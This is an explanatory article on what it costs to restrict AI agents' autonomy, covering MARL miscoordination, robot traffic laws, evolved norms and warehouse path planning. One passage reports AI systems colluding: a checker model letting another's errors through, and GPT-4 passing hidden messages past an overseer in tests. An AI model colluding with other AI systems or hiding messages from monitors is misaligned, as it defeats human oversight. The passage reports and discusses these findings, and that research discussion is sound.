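# What it costs to restrict AI agents' autonomy in order to prevent unwanted coordination

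## Unwanted coordination, ways to prevent it, and how to measure the cost

An AI agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents. Robots share warehouse floors, sellers' pricing programs react to one another's prices, and several instances of a language model split the work on a piece of software. Each agent may do exactly what its designer intended while the group does something nobody planned. For example, two robots may block each other in a doorway, or pricing programs may settle on prices well above the competitive level.

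Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that arises from agents' interaction and that nobody specified for any individual agent. It can be welcome, as when ants find food together. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. They judge it good or bad only at the level of the whole system, by the purpose the system serves.

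A designer can try to prevent unwanted coordination by imposing limits on what agents may do or by relying on norms that the agents pick up themselves. Limits may rule out some good choices. The resulting loss to the group is hard to estimate because unrestricted agents often perform badly too.

### Agents that learn together

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A programmer can write the policy by hand, or the agent can learn it by trial and error through reinforcement learning. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to favour actions that brought more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way in a shared environment. Their policies together form the joint policy.

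Much of this research concerns teams. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard model of a team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which every agent receives the same reward but sees only its own part of the environment and acts only on what it sees. In this model, at least one of the best joint policies always involves no randomness.

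Agents that learn together change their policies at the same time, so an action that worked early in training may fail later. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one difficulty of multi-agent learning, along with each agent's partial view of the environment and the need to learn coordinated actions.

### Miscoordination and collusion

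*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether they should cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their actions. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where they should not.

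The robots in the doorway miscoordinate, and so did the driving models in an experiment by Hammond and colleagues. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, with drivers pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, with drivers pulling to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. Copies without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model had learned a workable rule. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a better one might notice the mismatch. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater capability may make worse.

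Collusion usually means coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of others, and price-fixing is the textbook case. Hammond and colleagues also apply the term to agents with compatible aims whose cooperation defeats the purpose of the system, for instance when a model assigned to check another's work lets errors through.

The choice of restriction depends on which failure it is meant to prevent. A rule to keep right solves the problem with the ambulance but does nothing to prevent a price agreement. Cutting the link between two agents makes a price agreement harder to reach, but it also removes the easiest way for them to settle who goes through the door first. Dividing up territory keeps robots from colliding, but when sellers divide up territory, that may itself be the cartel agreement.

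### Limits from outside and norms from within

An external constraint is a limit, set from outside, on what agents may do and when, where or with whom they may do it. The simplest is an assigned task, such as having one robot fetch shelves and another pack. A fixed ordering determines which agent acts first, plans first or has right of way. A partition divides space, work or resources and reserves each part for one agent or group. Designers can combine these. For example, a traffic code for robots (a "social law" in the literature) may include both lanes and rights of way.

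A learned norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that agents acquire through training or interaction and that other agents' responses sustain. It need not be written down. Hammond and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which MARL agents established conventions and switched between them, even to the detriment of their own objectives when coordination required it. But a norm fits the group that developed it. Each driving model had a workable norm until it met a partner with a different one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a rule or policy was made for and those in which it is used. Distribution shift can also affect external constraints. For example, a fixed order for robots going through a door makes little sense once the robot that should go first has broken down.

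After choosing a limit, the designer must decide whether to make violations impossible or to detect and penalise them. Researchers who study norms among artificial agents call the first approach regimentation and the second enforcement, though *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) counts both as enforcement and calls them "regimented" and "regulated". Regimentation rules out violations and reduces the agents' autonomy, according to *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), while sanctions only discourage violations.

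*Governing Governance* (2017) adds two drawbacks of regimentation. First, someone must be able to program the agent or build the barrier, which is often impossible when the agent belongs to someone else. Second, a barrier allows no exceptions, though a driver in an emergency may have good reason to break the speed limit. A fine for boarding a train without a ticket allows exceptions, but it requires guards and a further rule for passengers who refuse to pay.

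The standard way to regiment agents that learn is an action mask. Before the agent chooses, the software sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero, and the agent draws from the rest. In an example from *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), three actions are equally likely and the mask removes one, so the probability of each of the other two rises from a third to a half. The mask also applies during training, so the agent spends no time exploring forbidden actions.

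In 2022, Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI systems set to check one another would not necessarily collude, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. He argued that collusion is easy for a few similar agents that communicate freely and meet repeatedly, but fragile when the agents are many and different, information flows only through narrow channels, each decision stands alone, and one defector can spoil the plan. Ordinary engineering already favours the conditions that make collusion fragile, since it makes sense to have some systems propose answers and others criticise them, each with the information its job requires. Drexler claimed only that collusion-resistant arrangements exist. He gave reasons to think they are practical but did not measure how much they reduce performance.

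Critics replied that systems far cleverer than their designers would find a way to cooperate if all of them stood to gain, and that copies of one model have little reason to betray each other. Narrow channels can also carry hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 got such messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. These objections count more against the claim that separation makes collusion impossible than against the more modest claim that it makes collusion harder.

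### Capability cost

The capability cost of a constraint is the performance a group loses under it, compared with a stated alternative on the same task:

capability cost = score of the alternative − score under the constraint

When a lower figure is better, as with the number of steps a job takes, the cost is the figure with the constraint minus the figure without it. If the constraint helps, the cost is negative.

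At first sight it never should be. A constraint removes joint policies from the set that the agents may use and adds none. Write J(π) for the expected score of a joint policy π, Π for the set of all joint policies, and C for the smaller set that the constraint allows. Then

max J(π) over C ≤ max J(π) over Π

because the best member of a part cannot beat the best member of the whole. The inequality concerns the best policy available, however, and real learners seldom find it.

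The climbing game, a test problem from 1998, shows the difference. Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents should play action 1. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) examines learners that begin by choosing at random. For A, action 1 brings 11, −30 or 0 with equal probability, an average of about −6.3. Action 2 averages −7.7 and action 3 averages +3.7. B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and +1.7. Both agents therefore drift towards action 3, and in the experiments, with 50 runs for each method, they settled there, at a reward of 5. B could have gained a point by moving to action 2, but by then the agents presumably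 try little else. Training the agents with an evaluator that sees both their actions, and so can learn the whole table, did not prevent this. A single controller choosing for both agents reached 11.

The following arithmetic illustrates the effect of constraints and is not from Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Forbidding both agents action 1 lowers the best achievable reward from 11 to 7. Yet learners that start at random among the remaining actions tend towards action 3 for A and action 2 for B, which yields 6, and A then gains by switching to action 2. They can therefore reach 7, more than they got without constraints. Alternatively, assigning action 1 to A and leaving B unrestricted gives B a choice between rewards of 11, −30 and 0, so the pair scores 11. This assignment removes six of the nine joint actions but keeps the best one.

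Each constraint has a different cost depending on the alternative:

| Constraint | Reward reached | Cost against the optimum (11) | Cost against the same learners left free (5) | Cost against a group with only A assigned (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 forbidden to both | 7 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| A assigned action 1 | 11 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Both assigned action 1 | 11 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Comparing a rule with the optimum shows how much room for improvement remains. For an engineer deciding whether to impose any rule at all, the relevant comparison is with the same agents left free. The last column compares each rule with a partly constrained group, which helps in deciding how strict to be. Once A has its assignment, assigning B too gains nothing in this game, and it would do harm in a game where B had to react to something only B could see.

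Even the score of unrestricted agents depends on how they learn. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a learner whose optimistic update keeps it from abandoning a promising action when a partner's early mistakes lead to bad results. It reaches the optimum of the climbing game, where the ordinary version gets stuck. Agents banned from action 1 score 4 points lower than the optimistic learners but 2 points higher than Lyu and colleagues' learners. The weaker learners are still a realistic comparison, as *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the game as a test because many algorithms fail to stabilise at the best solution.

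Agents that are free to choose their own actions sometimes fail in ways that training cannot fix. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) considers tasks in which exactly K of N agents must act. If each agent decides independently and acts with the same probability p, the best choice is p = K/N, and success remains uncertain. With two agents and one job, the chance that exactly one acts is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If a designer chooses in advance which agent will act, the task succeeds every time. But the right agent for the job may vary from one occasion to the next, and a fixed assignment cannot adapt to that.

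Stappert and colleagues found that masks, which block some of an agent's possible actions, improved results in some cases and worsened them in others, though they tested only single agents. In one task, a program could switch off the air conditioning at most three times a day and had to keep electricity use below a threshold. Without a mask, it solved none of the test cases. With the strictest mask, which allowed switching off only when forecast demand was high, it solved between 34 and 100 per cent, depending on how noisy the forecasts were. Loose masks did no better than no mask. In a second task, keeping stock with uncertain delivery times, the masks followed a rule of thumb that is not optimal when lost sales are cheap. In that case, they raised average costs from 3.27 to 3.56 or 3.79. When each lost sale cost four times as much, masks of the same kind lowered average costs from 8.31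 to 7.93 or 8.11.

### Chasing and blocking on a grid

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, built two toy worlds where unwanted coordination, its cause and its cure are all small enough to inspect. Their formal definition starts from a specification F, a test that a behaviour either passes or fails. Emergence is present when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

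Here π₁ to πₙ are the individual agents' policies, π is the joint policy they form, and ∧ means "and". The definition covers any case where testing each agent alone gives a different verdict from testing the group, whether the group does better or worse than its members.

Altmann and colleagues attribute the harmful cases to designers having to express a goal for the whole system as rewards and observations for separate agents. These local specifications only approximate the goal, so every agent can satisfy its own specification while the group fails to achieve the goal. Training adds a second approximation, since a learned policy usually meets even its local specification only most of the time.

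Both worlds are grids on which two agents move up, down, left or right. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target it reaches. Altmann and colleagues used planners, which compute a short route through all the targets, and reinforcement learners, which see only their own position and that of the nearest target. They prepared each agent separately and then put the two together, as a factory might combine machines from different vendors.

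In the first world, the targets are coins along a quarter circle. One agent starts equally far from the upper left coin and the lower right coin, and the other starts closer to the lower right one. If the first agent happens to head for the lower right coin, the second agent gets there first and keeps reaching each following coin first, so the first agent collects nothing. In the five-coin example, the job took 20 steps, the same number the second agent would have needed alone.

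Altmann and colleagues replaced the planners' uniform step cost of −1 with −0.55 − 0.05y, where y is the agent's vertical position. The slight slope in cost breaks the tie and sends the first agent upwards. They also changed how the learners measure distance, so that a coin counts as further away if another agent stands on the path to it. With either change, the first agent collected two coins and the second three. They then tested 20 random arrangements of 2 to 12 coins along the quarter circle. Chasing appeared in 15 of them, and the changes saved at least four steps on average.

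The second world has two rooms with a door between them, and each agent's target lies in the other's room. The agents start at equal distances from the door, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends at its 30-step limit, and neither reaches its target. For the planners, the step costs were again changed, this time non-linearly, to make the two routes unequal in length. The pair then finished in 16.8 steps on average. The learners were given an auxiliary target, an extra cell that one agent must visit first when both are equally far from their goals. This detour takes two steps, and the pair finished in 13 steps. Only six of the ten training runs converged, and the figure of 13 covers only those six.

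The remedies at the door have a strongly negative cost compared with leaving the same agents untreated. The step counts understate this benefit because the run was cut off at 30 steps, and the blocked pair would never have finished. The learners' solution takes about two more steps than an agent needs when it has the building to itself.

The changed distance measure uses the other agent's position, so it can work for new arrangements of coins, although Altmann and colleagues point out that it reacts late when two paths cross only just before the coin. The sloping step cost worked across the random arrangements, but these were all on the same quarter circle. The remedies at the door are specific to one floor plan, so if the door moves, someone has to work out new step costs or find a new place for the extra cell.

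These remedies change what the agents treat as near or worth avoiding, without forbidding anything. Altmann and colleagues did not try an external constraint, but a designer could, for example, assign the two upper coins to the first agent and the three lower ones to the second. The chase could not begin, and the work would divide just as it did after the repair. But if that kind of assignment stayed in place when all the coins happened to lie beside the second agent, the first would have to cross the grid for coins its partner could have picked up in passing. If the first agent broke down, its coins would stay where they were.

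A fixed order could give the left agent right of way at the door. The right agent would also have to keep clear of the cell the left agent leaves through, and because the grid has no waiting move, it would have to step aside, adding perhaps a step or two. This rule doesn't depend on coordinates, so it would work for a door anywhere in the wall. But it would also hold up the right agent at an empty doorway whenever the left agent was late.

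## Traffic laws for robots on a grid

A right-of-way rule for two robots at one door can be written in a sentence, but rules for a whole building take more thought, especially if different people program the robots. In the early 1990s, Stanford University planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building and let members of the department program them individually. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who worked there, asked how much freedom a designer should remove in advance so that robots wouldn't have to negotiate while running. They addressed the question in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and at greater length in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

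They rejected two extremes. One person could program all the robots, but would have to revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Or everyone could program freely and let the robots settle conflicts as they arose, but then the robots might have to bargain at every step, or a central controller might get more requests than it could handle. A rule such as "keep to the right" avoids most head-on meetings and still lets each programmer choose their robot's route.

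### Useful laws and how hard they are to find

A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations. Shoham and Tennenholtz write it as a set of pairs (a, φ), each meaning that a robot may not take action a whenever condition φ is true.

A traffic law must let robots move as well as prevent collisions, since a ban on all movement would also prevent collisions. The designer therefore lists the states that robots may need to travel between, called focal states. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, a robot has a lawful plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever the other robots lawfully do. Tightening a law can help or hurt, because it makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer plans.

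Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but the known methods for finding one may take time that grows exponentially with the number of states a robot can be in. Shoham and Tennenholtz thought this tolerable because the designer searches only once, before the robots start. The search also becomes manageable when a robot's state splits into a few components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. Sometimes no search is needed, because a person can see without simulating any robot's route that a rule such as keeping right works. Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote their traffic laws by hand.

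### The snake and the streets

The m robots move on an n × n grid, where n is even. In each time unit, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Robots receive destinations at unpredictable times and only have to pass through them. A step normally takes one unit of time and one of energy, but a step from rest takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1.

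If the robots cannot sense one another, Shoham and Tennenholtz send them all around a single loop that visits every cell. The loop runs right along the bottom row, up the right-hand column and left along the top row, then snakes back down through the remaining cells. Because the robots all move at the same time, they never collide, and each reaches any destination in fewer than n² steps.

Without the snake law, a robot alone on a 4 × 4 grid needs 2 steps to get from the bottom left corner to the cell two rows above. Under the law, it goes three cells right, three up, three left and one down, which takes 10 steps. The capability cost is 8 steps, even when no other robots are on the grid. Averaged over all pairs of different cells, a trip takes 8 steps under the law and about 2.7 without it. The ratio grows with the size of the grid. On a 100 × 100 grid, the averages are 5,000 and about 67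 steps.

Robots that can see the adjacent cells can do much better. Shoham and Tennenholtz's second law gives them streets:

1. Lay a coarse grid of streets over the floor, so that the blocks between them measure 2m × 2m cells.
2. Make every street one-way, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions.
3. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
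4. A robot may turn only k times, where k is a small number, before it enters the block that contains its destination.
5. Inside the block, the robot drives along the lowest row until it reaches the end or finds another robot in front. It waits there for 2n + ckm time units and then finishes the row if it has to. From the end of the row, it crosses the block to a fixed exit cell by any shortest path, passing through its destination on the way, and rejoins the streets.
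6. Otherwise it may not stop unless the robot in front has stopped.

The shortest paths across a block all have the same length, so a robot that sets off earlier always stays closer to the exit than one that sets off later, whichever of these paths they choose. Because the two cannot meet, robots keep some choice of route even in the most tightly regulated part of the floor.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the street law prevents all collisions and that a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes at most t + 2n time units, plus a remainder that becomes negligible on large floors. The number of robots must not grow faster than the square root of n. Most of the delay comes from the wait inside the block, which saves energy because the robots can switch off their engines and seldom have to stop and restart. Without the wait, a trip takes about ct time units.

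The table applies the largest terms of these formulas to a 100-step trip on a 100 × 100 floor with five robots and c = 1.5.

| Rule | What a robot must sense | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone on the floor | nothing | 100 |
| Streets without the wait | adjacent cells | 150 |
| Streets with the wait | adjacent cells | 300 |
| Robots take turns to move | adjacent cells | 500 |
| Snake | nothing | up to 9,900 |

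The street law with the wait slows short trips proportionally more. A 10-step trip takes about 210 time units, or 21 times as long as it would for a robot alone on the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate quickly and cheaply might be more valuable than a sophisticated communication scheme.

All these costs are measured against a robot that has the floor to itself, which is impossible in a crowded building. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not compare their laws with robots that negotiate, or with a central planner that ranks the robots and plans their paths in that order. Their results give an upper bound on what the law costs, but they don't show that it works better than the methods it was meant to replace.

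The street law also assumes an open square floor, so a shelf left across a one-way street would break the guarantee. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) note more generally in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* that norms designed in advance usually stay fixed for the life of a system and can become irrelevant as its surroundings change. One remedy is to compute a new law with an algorithm such as the one in Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz (1997), *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots*. It generates useful laws for grid-like floors with obstacles anywhere, as long as the floor is "2-connected", meaning that closing any single cell never cuts it in two. This condition excludes floors such as two rooms joined by a door one cell wide.

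### Removing as little freedom as possible

Many laws may be useful on the same floor, and some forbid far more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed two criteria for choosing among them, minimality and simplicity. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. A law is simpler than another if robots need to distinguish fewer situations to obey it.

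Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's main example is a ring of stations. At each step, a robot can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay put, and it sees two stations in each direction. The law "always move clockwise" is useful and as simple as a law can be, since a robot needs no sensors to follow it, but it is not minimal. They found a minimal law under which a robot may not stay put if the station directly behind it is occupied, and may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free. A robot can then always move forward safely, because any robot just ahead has to move on. On a ring of 12 stations, a robot that wants to reach the station behind it needs 11 steps under the simple law but only one under the minimal law, provided that the two stations behind it are free.

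The extra freedom is meant for changes the designer did not foresee, such as new goals or new abilities. But the minimal law depends on working sensors, and a robot that can't see behind it may break the law without detecting it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a country road, which is safe only if drivers can see oncoming cars. At night with poor headlamps, a ban on overtaking may be better. The two criteria therefore guard against different kinds of distribution shift, and no law on the ring satisfies both.

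On the square grid, one law has robots drive right along the bottom row, then travel from the lower right corner to the upper left, choosing between left and up at most cells. They then drive down the left-hand column and start again. Every step between the two corners takes a robot one cell further from the lower right, so robots that passed that corner at different times cannot collide. The street law keeps robots apart in the same way inside its blocks, but here the method covers the whole floor. A lap takes 4(n − 1) steps, which is 396 on a 100 × 100 floor, compared with 10,000 for the snake. Neither law requires robots to see each other, so the snake's extra restrictions bring very little benefit.

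Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also loosened a law that assigns one program a special role. Several computer programs must agree on a value, 0 or 1, by a deadline. Under the strict law, one of them, the "general", sends a value in the first round, and the others send nothing and adopt that value. Under a minimal law, any program may send the value it started with, and all programs adopt the majority value from the first round in which any are sent. The general has to send a value only if no other program has done so by the second-to-last round. The programs for which the decision matters most can therefore influence it.

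However, loosening a law is hard to automate. Deciding whether a useful law would stay useful if one forbidden action became legal is NP-hard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give an efficient method only for the special case where each agent's basic goal is to follow a plan fixed in advance.

### When a robot gains by breaking the law

The guarantees hold only if every robot obeys the traffic laws. On the 4 × 4 floor, the robot in the bottom left corner could save eight steps by driving up the column against traffic. If that column is usually empty, a programmer in a hurry might accept the risk.

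In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein designed negotiation rules for machines from different makers. To guard against such temptations, one of their criteria was stability, meaning that no maker should have an incentive to build a machine that departs from the agreed strategy. They considered this especially important in open systems, where newcomers keep arriving with their own goals. Stanford's building would have been an open system.

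Shoham and Tennenholtz had themselves asked how vulnerable their robots would be to rogues. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), Tennenholtz acknowledged that work on social laws had neglected stability. He considered cautious agents, which judge each action by its worst possible outcome. A law is stable for them if all lawful actions guarantee the same payoff and no forbidden action guarantees more while the other agent obeys. Some encounters have no stable law, and finding one is intractable in general. But a law that leaves agents several options can be stable where no law prescribing a single action to each would be, because an agent considering cheating must then allow for everything the other may lawfully do.

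In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) let norms compete in a simulation and kept those that agents had no reason to abandon. Cars drove through a junction of two roads on a 7 × 7 grid. They started without norms and could go or stop. A central program detected collisions and treated each new kind of dangerous situation as a game. For two cars meeting at a corner, it generated four norms: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. It assigned each norm to a quarter of the cars and scored each car 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely.

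Successful norms then spread, as if drivers imitated those who did well. If F is the share of cars that hold a norm, f the norm's fitness (its payoffs weighted by how often they occur) and Θ the average fitness of all the norms in the game, the new share is

F′ = F + F(f − Θ)

Morales and colleagues work through a case in which half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Each of the four possible pairings then has a probability of a quarter. A car that never gives way scores only when it comes from the right and the other car gives way, so its fitness is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. A car that gives way to the right scores 0.7 whenever it comes from the left, whichever kind of car it meets. When it comes from the right, it scores 1 if the other car gives way and 0 if not. Its fitness is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.7 + 1) = 0.6. The average fitness is 0.425, so in the next round the share of cars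 that give way to the right rises from 50 to about 59 per cent.

In 1,000 simulations, the cars took an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps to settle. By then, the program had found 64 kinds of dangerous situation. Where one car had to yield, the cars settled on giving way to the right in 49 per cent of cases and to the left in 51 per cent. Where both had to stop, they always learned to stop. Behind a moving car that might brake, they settled on driving on despite the risk in about a tenth of cases.

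Morales and colleagues then tested stability directly. They started 100 simulations with every car following one of the evolved sets of norms, and kept introducing cars that followed random alternatives for 400 rounds. The original norms prevailed in all 100 simulations.

This answers the stability objection only where drivers want what the designer wants. When Morales and colleagues set the reward for stopping safely to 0, the same as for a collision, the cars settled on norms that prevented no collisions. When they set it to 1, the same as for moving on, the cars gave way to each other forever. Rewards of 0.7 and 0.8 worked best, producing norms that prevented up to 93 per cent of collisions. Morales and colleagues did not report journey times, so we don't know how much these norms slowed the cars. They note that their method cannot produce norms that serve a common goal against the agents'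 own interests, and suggest adding sanctions. By the same logic, sellers who profit from high prices could evolve a stable norm of keeping them high.

### Conventions that emerge from repeated meetings

Morales and colleagues' central program detects every collision and distributes the norms. Shoham and Tennenholtz had earlier studied agents without such a program in *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997). They imagined factory robots that have worked for five years when new parts arrive. The robots can join the parts with either of two connectors, as long as they all use the same one. Because the connectors were invented after the robots were built, a designer could only have given the robots a rule for learning from experience which one to use.

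In the experiments, two of 100 agents met at random in each round and chose between two actions. Both gained a point if their choices matched and lost one if they didn't. Each agent switched actions if the other action had earned it more in total than its current one over the period it remembered. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, with a long enough memory, such a group will almost certainly reach a convention given enough time, and will then never leave it. They also proved that any rule based only on an agent's own experience needs at least on the order of n log n meetings to bring n agents to agreement. An agent that starts with the wrong action can't change until it has been drawn at least once.

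The simple rule came close to that limit when agents had the right amount of memory. Agents that remembered the last 3n rounds all agreed within 3n log n rounds. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 1,400 rounds for 100 agents, or about 28 meetings per agent.

A longer memory hindered agreement, because old meetings reflect choices that other agents have since abandoned. Agents with a full memory reached 85 per cent agreement within 800 rounds in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents erased their memory each time they changed their action, the number rose to 3,298. But erasing everyone's memory at frequent fixed intervals slowed agreement, because it left agents with too little information. The best window was between 2n and 3n rounds, which covers about four to six of an agent's own meetings.

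The less often agents updated their choice, the fewer trials ended in agreement. Shoham and Tennenholtz had thought that agents might do better if they waited a little and gathered evidence before reconsidering. Once the gap between updates exceeded about 100 rounds, agents did better if they discarded all evidence from before the last update. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't show how quickly a settled group would change its convention if the old one stopped working.

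The payoffs mattered a great deal. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* likewise reports that reinforcement learners' conventions for resolving conflicts varied in stability and efficiency with the payoffs. Shoham and Tennenholtz also tried their rule on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors −2 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim −3. The same theorem guarantees that cooperation eventually emerges, but it took so long that they judged the rule useless for most practical purposes. A law against defection would bring cooperation from the first round and raise each agent's guaranteed payoff from −2 to 1, but this assumes a central authority that can ensure compliance.

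## Fixed and learned priorities among warehouse robots

A warehouse operator usually owns all of its robots, so it has little reason to worry about rogue robots. It can also control them more tightly than a traffic law would, by having a central computer plan every robot's path. The plan then has to specify which robot gives way when two paths cross, and the simplest method is to rank the robots in a fixed order.

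Researchers call the task multi-agent path finding. As in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, robots on a grid move one cell at a time or wait. Here, though, each robot has a start cell and a target cell, and swapping cells in one step also counts as a collision. A good plan has a low sum of arrival times. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so planners for large fleets produce good plans that may not be the best.

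### Planning one robot at a time

In prioritized planning, a method from 1987, the computer ranks the robots and plans for them in that order. The first robot gets its shortest path. Each later robot gets the quickest path that avoids those already planned, which the computer treats as moving obstacles. This replaces one large joint search with a series of small ones, but it means no robot ever waits for one ranked below it.

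Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2019), in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, worked out when the method fails. One of their examples is a corridor of five cells in a row, with a side cell next to cell 3. Robot 1 starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Robot 2 starts in cell 3 and has to reach cell 2. If robot 2 plans first, it moves one cell and stops in cell 2, where it blocks robot 1 for good. If robot 1 plans first, it drives straight through while robot 2 steps aside:

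| Time | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 1 | cell 2 | side cell |
| 2 | cell 3 | side cell |
| 3 | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 4 | cell 5 | cell 2 |

(The path that Ma and colleagues print for robot 2 omits the wait at time 2, without which the robots would collide.)

Some solvable problems have no workable order. Suppose robot 2 instead starts in cell 5 and has to reach cell 1, so the robots must swap ends. Whichever robot plans first drives straight through and passes cell 3 at time 2. The other needs the side cell to get out of the way, but it can't reach cell 3 before time 2 either. But if robot 1 waits one step in cell 2, robot 2 can move into the side cell, and both arrive within six steps. Prioritized planning can't find this plan, because neither robot would wait if it had planned first.

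Even the right order may leave a robot stuck. In an example with three robots, the first has two equally short paths, and one of them blocks another robot.

A fixed order that works may still produce a longer plan than necessary. Ma and colleagues constructed a problem whose best plan takes a total of 48 steps, while any fixed order takes at least 49, or about 2 per cent more. In the best plan, robot 1 goes ahead of robot 2 at one crossing and behind it at a later one, which a single ranking can't reproduce.

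If a building lets every robot wait at its start and its target for as long as necessary without blocking the others, every robot can reach its target under any priority order. In the worst case, each robot stays at its start until all those ranked above it have arrived. A designer could provide these waiting places by adding parking bays off the aisles, though a bad order might still slow the robots down.

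### Searching for an order

Ma and colleagues' alternative, priority-based search, starts with no ranking. It gives every robot its shortest path and looks for a collision. When it finds one, it tries ranking the two robots each way, starting with the ranking that gives the lower total, and replans for the robots that have to give way. It repeats this until no collisions remain, and goes back to an earlier choice if neither ranking works. In the first corridor, the shortest paths put both robots in cell 2 at time 1. Ranking robot 2 first leaves robot 1 without a path, so the search ranks robot 1 first and finds the plan in the table. It can't solve the second corridor, where no ranking works.

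On 20 × 20 grids, priority-based search stayed within 4 per cent of the optimal total on the problems that an optimal planner could also solve. An arbitrary fixed order gave totals more than 5 per cent above the optimum, and often much more. Ranking the robots with the shortest trips first gave totals almost as good as the search's, but failed more often than the other fixed orders because robots that arrived early blocked the rest.

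### Priorities that change as robots move

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which Okumura and colleagues introduced in 2019, plans only one step ahead. The highest-ranked robot chooses first and takes the neighbouring cell that brings it closest to its goal. If a lower-ranked robot is in that cell, it temporarily inherits the higher priority and has to move, pushing another robot if necessary. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, it stays put and the robot behind it tries a different cell. *winPIBT* (2019) explains that a robot's priority rises gradually until it reaches its goal and then drops.

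Because priorities rotate, every robot eventually gets top priority and reaches its goal. According to *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024), this guarantee requires every cell to lie on a loop. The five-cell corridor has no loops, and a one-cell-wide doorway between two rooms doesn't lie on one either. PIBT also assumes that a robot can leave its cell immediately when another pushes it. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that this assumption fails for robots that must first turn on the spot.

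PIBT is very fast but short-sighted. The highest-priority robot takes its best step even if that delays all the others, so the results can be arbitrarily bad, as *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) notes.

### Learning the order

Warehouse robots get a new task as soon as they finish one. An order that works well now may cause a jam a minute later, and with 120 robots there are more than 10¹⁹⁸ orders to choose from. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, trained a neural network to choose. Their system repeats the following cycle every five time steps:

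1. The computer works out each robot's shortest path to its next goals, ignoring the other robots.
2. The network reads these paths and draws up a ranking, choosing one robot at a time from the top down. It takes into account how each path unfolds and where the other robots would be at each moment. Since it chooses partly at random, it can produce several different rankings.
3. The planner computes paths for the next 20 steps under each of, say, five rankings. It keeps the ranking with the shortest average path, after adding a penalty for every robot that it could not find a path for.
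4. Robots without a path get their shortest path, even though it may lead to collisions. A repair step goes through all the robots in random order and inserts waits to prevent these.
5. The robots carry out the first five steps of the plan.

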